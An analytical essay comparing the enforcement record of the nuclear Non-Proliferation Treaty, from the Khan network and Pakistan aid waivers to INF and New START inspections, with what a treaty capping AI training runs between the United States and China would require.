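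Exporting countries could have made the Additional Protocol a condition of nuclear trade. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has asked for it before its members sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, with an alternative that suits Argentina and Brazil. The group has never agreed to require it for reactor sales.

The NPT lets its members enrich uranium and extract plutonium. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a grant programme on nuclear weapons at Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk that a patient government could therefore come very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty.

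The IAEA also seldom uses its powers. It can demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it has done this against a government's wishes only once, in North Korea in 1993. After Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, Syria let inspectors visit the site once. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The agency never demanded a special inspection. If Syria had safely refused one, the inspectors might have looked weaker, but because the agency made no demand, nobody found out whether Syria would refuse.

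### Israel, Pakistan and India

Israel, India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and the United States eventually accommodated all three. In each case an American president decided that some other interest mattered more than nonproliferation.

Israel began building a reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s with French help. In July 1963 President Kennedy warned the Israeli prime minister that American support would be in serious jeopardy unless the United States could find out what the reactor was for. American scientists then visited about once a year, but Israel controlled what they saw. By 1967 it had secretly built a bomb. In September 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an informal understanding. Israel would not test a weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States ended the visits and stopped pressing Israel to join the NPT. Nixon's advisers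 had considered holding back fighter jets that Israel wanted, but the Soviet Union was arming Egypt and Syria, and Nixon did not want to weaken a partner.

In 1976 the US Congress passed a law that cut off aid to countries importing enrichment technology without full safeguards. President Carter applied it to Pakistan in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress waived the ban, and the Reagan administration arranged $3.2 billion in aid over six years. From 1985 another law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so through 1989, although American intelligence agencies knew how advanced the programme was. Bush refused to certify this in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.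 Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States lifted most of its remaining sanctions in 2001 because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan again.

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. In July 2005 the United States announced that it would resume civilian nuclear trade with India, and in September 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India from its rules. India did not have to join the NPT or give up its weapons. The American government wanted a strong partner in Asia to balance China, and reactor companies wanted a new market.

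The Indian case is weaker evidence of low effort than it first appears. India had built the bomb decades earlier, so refusing to trade would not have taken it away. In return for the exemption, India also put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. Israel's silence may have given its neighbours less reason to start their own programmes. The Pakistani case is the strongest evidence of low effort among the three, because the United States relaxed its pressure while Pakistan was still building its first weapons.

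### The Khan network

Pakistan's programme also helped other countries. In the early 1970s, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because it preferred to watch him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because nobody had properly served him a summons.

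Khan built up Pakistan's enrichment plant, then sold the technology abroad. His network supplied Iran from about 1987 and Libya from about 1997, and also dealt with North Korea. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

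The ship was seized 16 years after the first deal with Iran and 28 years after Khan left the Netherlands. Intelligence agencies had a reasonable motive for waiting, since an early arrest might have left his suppliers and customers unknown. Meanwhile, his customers were acquiring centrifuge technology. The United States, which wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, did not punish the Pakistani government even after Khan confessed.

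Robichaud takes a more favorable view, writing that export controls worked surprisingly well even against Khan. They did make it harder to buy good parts, and Libya never got a centrifuge plant working, but Iran and North Korea did.

### Where governments tried hard

American pressure on Taiwan and South Korea was much more determined. In the early 1970s South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials threatened to block financing for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

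The United States needed more than one attempt to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme. Taiwan promised in 1976 to stop work on reprocessing, and the United States forced it to dismantle equipment the following year, but Taiwan resumed secret work in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of its nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA, and he left for the United States in January 1988. American officials confronted Taiwan's leaders with his information, and Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium for a weapon. The United States succeeded after more than ten years of attention, with a spy near the top of the programme and leverage over a government that could not survive without American protection.

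Sanctions on Iran were another serious effort. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, disconnected Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013. *The Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty and existential AGI risk*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the NPT works largely because the United States and its allies have this kind of financial control, as well as nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces. If so, nonproliferation budgets leave out most of the effort behind nonproliferation.

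Governments have also been willing to use force against Iran, and they did so before the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, the ordinary next step after finding a country in breach. Earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran were back in effect by November 2025, five months after the first air strikes, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025). The board did not report Iran until 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the first strikes. It was the board's first such report on the country in 20 years, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA's Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026).

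Iraq is the largest case. Inspectors uncovered its secret nuclear programme in 1991 and then destroyed what remained of it. Sanctions that began in August 1990 kept most of Iraq's oil off the market for years. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

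The Congressional Research Service estimated that the Iraq war cost the United States about $815 billion up to 2014, enough to fund IAEA verification for about 4,100 years at the present rate of spending. Nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war.

The Iraq war was a large effort, but how much of it counts as nonproliferation is debatable, because the American government also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons. The war was also aimed at a weapons programme that no longer existed, and inspections had already achieved what the war was supposed to achieve, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The respondent's claim is therefore wrong if it means that governments have never spent heavily on nonproliferation. They have spent heavily on a few countries, while neglecting cheap routine measures and excusing partners they needed.

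### What statistical studies find

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions has deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. American laws of the late 1970s made the threat credible, and governments that depended on the United States did not start programmes because they could see what they would lose. The governments that went ahead had the least to lose, so sanctions rarely stopped them. Miller therefore considers it misleading to judge sanctions by countries such as North Korea and Pakistan, which kept their weapons despite sanctions.

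Counting only the sanctions that governments imposed can greatly understate how often sanctions work. Suppose that 20 states want a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five start programmes, and sanctions then stop one. The success rate for imposed sanctions is one in five, but it rises to 16 in 20 when the states deterred by the threat are included.

Miller tested the idea on data from 1950 to 2000 and on the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that from the late 1970s on, dependence on the United States made a state less likely to start a weapons programme, but sanctions did little to stop programmes already under way.

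Promises of protection also appear to discourage proliferation. Bleek and Lorber, in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), found that states with a nuclear-armed protector were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Britain and France were exceptions, building nuclear weapons while they were members of NATO.

Research on supply has mostly studied the effects of sharing nuclear technology. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) attributed the risk more narrowly to sensitive help, such as weapon designs, bomb material and plants for making it. Both findings suggest that export controls are useful. Fuhrmann's also suggests that governments undermined their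 own nonproliferation efforts, because the United States spread reactors around the world from the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme, and the NPT promises more civilian nuclear help.

None of these results is very secure. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and with so few cases, a statistical model's results can change when researchers reclassify one or two of them. Protectors also choose their allies, so some protected states might not have wanted a bomb even without protection. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested about 30 proposed causes and found that most did little to predict which states would seek nuclear weapons.

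Sanctions, security guarantees and export controls seem to work best before a nuclear programme starts, and on countries that need something from the United States. Iran kept enriching uranium even after sanctions halved its oil exports.

### Forecasts and reluctant states

People who think nonproliferation has gone well usually compare the results with what experts once expected. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. His forecast drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973 (listed in Robichaud).

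| State on McNamara's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | Built a bomb in 1967 |
| India | Tested a device in 1974 and weapons in 1998 |
| South Africa | Built six weapons from about 1979, then dismantled them |
| Australia, Germany, Japan, Sweden | Never built any |

Only two of the eight countries on McNamara's list had a bomb by 1973, and only four have ever had one. The list left out Pakistan and North Korea, which both have nuclear weapons today. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and motive to follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons since.

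These forecasts are a poor measure of what nonproliferation policy achieved. Kennedy was trying to win support for a test ban, so he had reason to describe a frightening future. Most forecasters also assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability had yet resisted the temptation to build one. If that assumption was wrong, the number of nuclear states would have stayed well below the forecasts even with weak enforcement.

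Robichaud thinks it was wrong. He argues that there are only nine nuclear states because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. For most of the treaty's members, nuclear weapons have little military or political use. Some leaders turned against them out of horror at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and regional agreements let neighbours reassure one another. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed one that opened for signature in 1967.

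This explanation is hard to separate from the effects of policy, because policy also changes what governments want. A country under American protection needs a bomb less, and one that expects sanctions has more reason not to start a weapons program. The histories of individual countries help a little. Sweden had no formal protector and stopped largely because of the expense, which supports Robichaud. South Korea and Taiwan wanted weapons and stopped under pressure, so for them the effort was probably decisive. There seem to have been few such cases, and governments could concentrate on them because so many other countries needed no persuading.

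This limits how much supporters of an AI treaty can infer from the nuclear record. If most states never wanted the bomb, a modest effort was enough to keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. Nearly every large economy wants more capable AI, and so do the companies that build it. An AI treaty enforced with the same effort would have to restrain far more unwilling parties.

### Would more effort have worked?

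Governments could have done more to prevent proliferation, but doing more would not necessarily have succeeded. For example, a doubled verification budget would cost less than 0.2% of what the nuclear states spend on their arsenals, and it would pay for more inspectors, better laboratories and more frequent visits. But it would not get inspectors into Iran's tunnels or remove the measurement error at a large plutonium plant.

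Harsher punishment might also have failed in some countries. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led Pakistan when its weapons programme began, had said that Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves if necessary to get a bomb. The United States cut off aid in 1979 and again in 1990, and the programme continued both times. Another cut-off in the mid-1980s, when aid was at its highest, might have had more effect, but nobody can be sure.

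The best reply is that in some countries, the result changed when the effort did. Taiwan resumed secret work after the first American intervention and stopped after the second. South Korea gave up its French plant only when its alliance was at stake. The system as a whole also changed, as exporters tightened their controls after India's test and inspectors gained new powers after the discovery of Iraq's programme. Robichaud concludes from this that weak initial rules are no cause for despair, because governments can strengthen them after a warning.

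Extra effort to prevent proliferation has probably worked, mostly on governments that depended on whoever was applying the pressure. This partly supports the respondent's argument. An AI treaty could have similar success with small and medium-sized countries that rely on American chips, markets or protection. The record gives much less reason to think pressure would move a determined government that can manage on its own.

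### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT meet every five years to review it. Their latest conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026 after four weeks, was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts in search of a text that everyone could accept. According to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), by the last draft he had removed the references to North Korea, a call to stop producing fissile material for weapons, and criticism of countries that are expanding their arsenals. He had also cut long passages on Iran's safeguards violations and the attacks against its nuclear sites to a single paragraph, which included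 the line that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Members still could not agree on that paragraph, and Viet did not put the text to a decision.

The United States said it would have accepted the final draft and blamed Iran for holding the other members hostage. Iran pointed out that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked it. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to reach consensus to references to Iran that the United States apparently insisted on including. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such disputes.

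The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called a third failure to agree on the document "disastrous for this regime". That seems too strong, because the document would have provided no money or inspectors, and the treaty's 191 members have the same legal obligations as before. The document needs unanimous support, so one determined government can block it however hard the others try. The failure is therefore better evidence about the quarrel over Iran than about effort in general.

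The abandoned drafts are more informative, because even in a nonbinding text, members would not name North Korea, the only country to have left the treaty and built a bomb. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) sums up the conference as showing strong verbal support but weak follow-through. The members' late payments to the IAEA fit that description.

### Would governments try harder over AI?

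The nuclear record can also count against the respondent. Nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and governments have known this for decades. If they paid their inspectors late and excused their friends despite that danger, they may well do the same with AI. The American officials who sent aid to Pakistan in the 1980s knew about its nuclear programme and were not short of money, but they wanted the Soviet army out of Afghanistan more than they wanted to stop a Pakistani bomb. Governments under an AI treaty would have many competing interests too, including economic growth and military advantage.

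One reply is that leaders had room to be lax about nuclear weapons that they would not have with superintelligence. A Pakistani bomb made the world more dangerous, but the United States could still deter Pakistan from using it. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave nobody able to deter anything. Leaders' past neglect of a danger they thought they could manage is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat one they thought would kill them. Like the respondent's argument from survival, this reply depends on leaders believing in the danger.

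Rival governments have also worked together on nonproliferation when it suited them both. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT from 1965 to 1968, while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Each then restrained its own allies, though limiting other countries' weapons is easier than limiting one's own.

Finally, governments can increase their efforts after a shock, as they did after India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme. By Robichaud's count, building a strong system still took three decades and several such shocks, and the members of an AI treaty would have to respond much faster.

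## Who would enforce a treaty against the great powers?

American pressure worked on Taiwan and South Korea because both needed American protection. No country has similar leverage over the United States or China, the two countries an AI training treaty would most need to restrain.

### The nuclear powers as a cartel

According to DAL, the simplest cynical explanation of the NPT is that the nuclear powers formed a cartel. Despite their quarrels, none of the five nuclear-weapon states wanted more nuclear rivals. The same five, now the permanent members of the UN Security Council, wrote and enforced rules for everyone else.

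DAL cites Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the article obliges states to complete negotiations on nuclear disarmament, not just hold them. The nuclear powers have not completed any, and nobody has been able to force them to.

The great powers have given up many weapons, though. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025, and nearly all of the reduction was American and Russian. France and China also stayed outside the NPT until 1992, so the cartel was looser than DAL implies. But the United States and Russia made their cuts through agreements with each other or by their own choice, mostly as the Cold War was ending, and each kept enough warheads to destroy the other. So the reductions fit DAL's view that the great powers disarm only as far as it suits them.

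MIRI's draft treaty would create a cartel too, with the United States and China as the first two members of its council. Together they have received more than four-fifths of the AI compute sold since 2022, so they could probably force most other countries to comply. But unlike the nuclear powers, they would have to give up the forbidden technology themselves. Each could also block action against itself in both the treaty's council and the Security Council.

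### From few to none

DAL argues that a total ban is harder to maintain than a generous limit, using nuclear warheads as an example. Suppose two countries agree to have 1,000 warheads each, and one secretly builds 1,800. The other could still destroy the cheater with its 1,000, so the extra 800 change little. But if they agree to have none and one secretly builds 800, the other has no warheads to retaliate with.

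DAL argues that North Korea's weapons protect it from invasion but do little else, because other countries have nuclear weapons too. If only North Korea had them, it could probably take over South Korea. Deterrence also makes occasional failures of the NPT tolerable, whereas even one failure of a ban on superintelligence would be intolerable.

DAL says that American and Russian treaties have always set fairly high limits for this reason, but the INF Treaty banned both countries from having any ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for everyone, and the United States finished destroying its declared stock under international inspection in 2023. Russia said it had done the same in 2017, but Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury the next year.

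The great powers could accept both bans because cheating would have brought only a small advantage. A country whose rival secretly kept a few medium-range missiles or some nerve gas would still have had its own long-range nuclear weapons. The great powers will sometimes accept a total ban, but these examples support DAL's explanation of why they usually refuse.

The only real nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had the bomb, and the United States did not dominate the world. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb a year later. But the Americans had only about 50 bombs at the time of the blockade and would have had to deliver them by aircraft, so their experience is a poor guide to what a country could do with 800 modern warheads.

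Most violations of an AI treaty would also give the violator a much smaller advantage than DAL's 800 warheads. A training run slightly above the cap would produce a model somewhat better than everyone else's. Rivals would still have their nuclear weapons, and if they still had their data centers, they could restart large training runs as soon as they discovered the violation. The violator would gain a decisive edge only if its system could turn a lead of a few months into control of its rivals' computers or weapons. Superintelligence, as MIRI defines it, could do that, so the argument from zero applies in full only to a run that produces it.

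### What a violator would have to believe

A government deciding whether to cheat would care about what it expects to gain, whether it could control the result, and what its rival is doing. The earlier comparison of gains and losses assumed that everyone else complied, but the following example does not.

Suppose a government assigns a value of +1 to lasting dominance, −1 to domination by its rival, 0 to neither side building a superintelligence, and −10 to losing control of one, whoever built it. If both sides try to build one, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system determines the outcome. Its builder has a probability q of losing control of it.

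| The government's choice | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, q = 5% | 0 | −1.45 |
| Cheat, q = 5% | +0.45 | −0.50 |
| Comply, q = 20% | 0 | −2.80 |
| Cheat, q = 20% | −1.20 | −2.00 |

If the government puts the risk at 5%, it faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which it does better to cheat whatever its rival does. If it puts the risk at 20%, it does better to comply if its rival complies and to cheat if its rival cheats. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will. The switch from one game to the other happens at a risk of one in eleven, the same level as in the earlier comparison.

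Above that point, the decision depends on p, the chance that the rival is already cheating. Cheating pays if

(1 − q) > 10 × q × (1 − p)

The last factor is included because a government's restraint prevents a disaster only if its rival shows restraint too. If q is 20%, the government should cheat once it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be cheating. That threshold rises to 90% if q is 50%, and falls to 10% if q is 10%, in which case even a mild suspicion would be enough reason to cheat.

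A government that fears losing control can therefore want a treaty without trusting it. Inspections would help a frightened government by lowering p. To comply, a confident government would also need to expect punishment for cheating. The example is crude because it ignores that a race might make both sides careless and raise the risk for everyone, which would favour compliance.

Leaders' statements suggest that belief in a prize for winning the AI race is stronger than fear of the technology. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). His administration uses "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean AI in general. Trump also called the technology "almost completely good" but added that it had some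 bad elements and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An essay in Lawfare argues against an AI race but accepts that the winner might gain unassailable military dominance, and that coming second could mean annihilation in a war.

Others worry more about control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that methods of controlling AI need time to catch up, and that the United States and China could help provide that time. Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, and nobody has reliable figures for the q either president would give.

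### How the superpowers checked each other

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missiles, because neither could force the other to comply. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed, visited former missile sites at short notice and monitored the factory gates.

One difficulty was that the banned SS-20 missile looked just like the SS-25, which the Soviet Union could keep. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Experts can check such a measurement against an objective standard, they write, but no comparable test can reliably detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. A cap on the size of training runs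 partly avoids this problem.

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States used its own intelligence to discover the Russian missile that it later called a violation. It raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. Russia denied that the missile's range was too long, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. In December 2017 the Trump administration put two Russian companies on an export blacklist and began research on a missile of its own. Russia kept its missile, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a previously banned missile sixteen days later.

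New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The parties exchanged data twice a year, gave each missile and bomber an identification number, and notified each other when they moved one. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose and showed them the warheads under covers, so they could count the warheads without seeing their design.

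Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the United States declared it in violation. The following month Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, and it expired in February 2026.

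The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *APEC Summit* (2026) that the presidents of the United States, Russia and China pledged in November 2026 to discuss reducing nuclear risks, which is far short of a new treaty. Global Times described three-way arms negotiations as neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

In both treaties, the instruments worked as long as the parties let inspectors use them, but the response to suspected cheating was weak. When the United States believed Russia was cheating, its strongest responses were to stop complying itself and then, in the INF case, to leave the treaty. That gave Russia something to lose, but it also freed Russia from its obligations.

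Each country could accept the collapse of these treaties because its nuclear weapons still deterred the other. Neither would have such protection against an uncontrolled system if an AI treaty collapsed. If China discovered an American violation and responded by training its own superintelligence, it would bring about the disaster the treaty was supposed to prevent. The threat to do so might still deter the United States from cheating, but carrying it out would help nobody.

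### What could anyone do to a violator?

A government that caught a great power training a forbidden model would have several options besides matching it.

| Response | Effect on the training run | Main difficulty against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Make it more costly but do not stop it | The target can veto UN sanctions and retaliate |
| Cutting off chips | Limits later runs but leaves installed chips working | The target may make its own chips |
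| Sabotage | Can delay or spoil the run | The saboteur has to find it in time |
| Military strikes | Can destroy the data center | The target has nuclear weapons |

In the earlier example, a government that puts the risk of losing control at 5% expects to gain 0.45 by cheating on a rival that complies. If it has a 50% chance of getting caught and the run would continue even then, sanctions would have to impose a penalty of 0.9 to deter it, almost as much as it thinks lasting dominance is worth. If its rival could stop any run it detected, an additional penalty of 0.45 would be enough.

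Cutting off chips is more targeted, and the United States already does it. On 16 November 2026, its Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the think tank IFP had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute abroad and get another 7% from smuggled chips. Losing both would set China back, but it would keep about three-fifths of its advanced compute.

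China can retaliate by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. It suspended its restrictions on exporting them to the United States and extended the suspension on 24 November, but a researcher at its commerce ministry said that it still had many options. Under a treaty, each side's ability to damage the other's chip supply might discourage minor cheating by both. But losing later imports would matter much less to a government that expected a decisive advantage from a single training run.

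Using chip restrictions in ordinary competition also weakens them as a punishment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies were placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose much of this leverage. China, in turn, could not easily cut off the chips that American companies buy from Taiwan without a war or blockade that would stop production for everyone.

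Some people would rely on sabotage instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, attack the power supply or the data center. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, with or without a treaty.

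The proposal has an advantage over sanctions because it aims to stop the training run as well as punish the country responsible. It also gives governments a selfish reason to act, since they would be protecting themselves from domination.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation objected in 2025 that comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence was misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, based on intelligence about what is happening inside a rival's computers. Waiting for certainty could mean acting too late, but acting sooner risks attacking a nuclear-armed country over a false alarm.

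The forecaster Peter Wildeford made related objections in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). He doubted that rivals could see each other's progress clearly, agree on what would justify an attack, or count on sabotage to work. Defenders can answer that nuclear deterrence also left doubt about when a country would act, and that even an uncertain threat can discourage a cautious government. But a government that expected sabotage would have more reason to put its data centers underground or spread training over many sites, which would make detection harder.

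A treaty could fix some of these problems by setting a clear compute threshold and giving inspectors access to data centers. Violations would then be easier to tell from ordinary computing, and the violator could not easily claim to be the victim of an unprovoked attack. MAIM therefore works better as a treaty's last resort than as a substitute for one, and MIRI's draft uses it in much this way.

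Governments may be unwilling to strike a great power. They have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. In July 1963 an American envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. The United States decided against attacking alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. If the United States held back when China had no bomb, it would need a much stronger reason to attack a Chinese data center today, as China would to attack an American one.

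### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about limiting it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed on a new round of AI safety talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Former officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That may be a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives China cause to be guarded.

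The first discussion took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, and China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi's state visit to Washington that week ended with an agreement to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

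Bessent described the agenda in a speech that November. The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not mention capping training or inspecting data centers.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone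 would monitor compliance.

Verification is therefore not on the official agenda. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and warning channel have no means of verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI development. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. In the payoff example, such contact might slightly lower each side's suspicion that the other is cheating, but neither side has yet made any promise about training.

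Even the warning channel lacks reliable information to pass on. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American federal law does not specifically require AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that China divides oversight among several agencies. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

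Trump's position is unclear. After speaking with Xi, he said they both wanted regulation, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He may want each country to regulate its own companies, which would not require China or the United States to let in the other's inspectors.

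Researchers outside government have gone further. On 24 November a group of Chinese and Western academics published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two countries could verify shared safety commitments and what they could learn from earlier cooperation.

In early December Trump and Xi were preparing to meet for the fourth time that year, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their armed forces were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow and there was disagreement inside the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An agreement to open data centers to each other's inspectors would require far more of both governments.

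## How much time has enforcement bought, and how much could it buy for AI?

The first person to reply to DAL asked only that an AI training treaty buy time. How much time nuclear enforcement has bought depends on what would have happened without it, and most disagreements about the results are about that.

A delay is how much later a state gets a bomb than it otherwise would have. It is easy to confuse with breakout time, which is how long the state would need to build a bomb if it decided to do so today. A government that never decides to build one can spend decades one year away from a bomb.

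| Case | Estimated effect | Assumption behind the estimate | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium freeze, 1994–2002 | First test up to eight years later | It would have needed four years from 1994, as it did from 2002 | A negotiated deal, with inspectors on site |
| Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Anything from several years gained to some lost | Disputed | Force |
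| The Iran deal of 2015 | Time to make bomb material up from 2–3 months to a year | Iran would use its declared plants | Negotiated limits and inspections |
| Strikes on Iran since June 2025 | Time to a finished bomb up from 3–6 months to 9–12 | Iran still has its enriched uranium | Force |

### North Korea's 21 years

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The treaty did little to slow it in the first nine years. A reactor ideally suited to making weapons plutonium started up at Yongbyon in the mid-1980s (History News Network, *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework*, 2006). North Korea put off its safeguards agreement until 1992 and separated plutonium with no inspectors present. It may have had 6 to 13 kg by then, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

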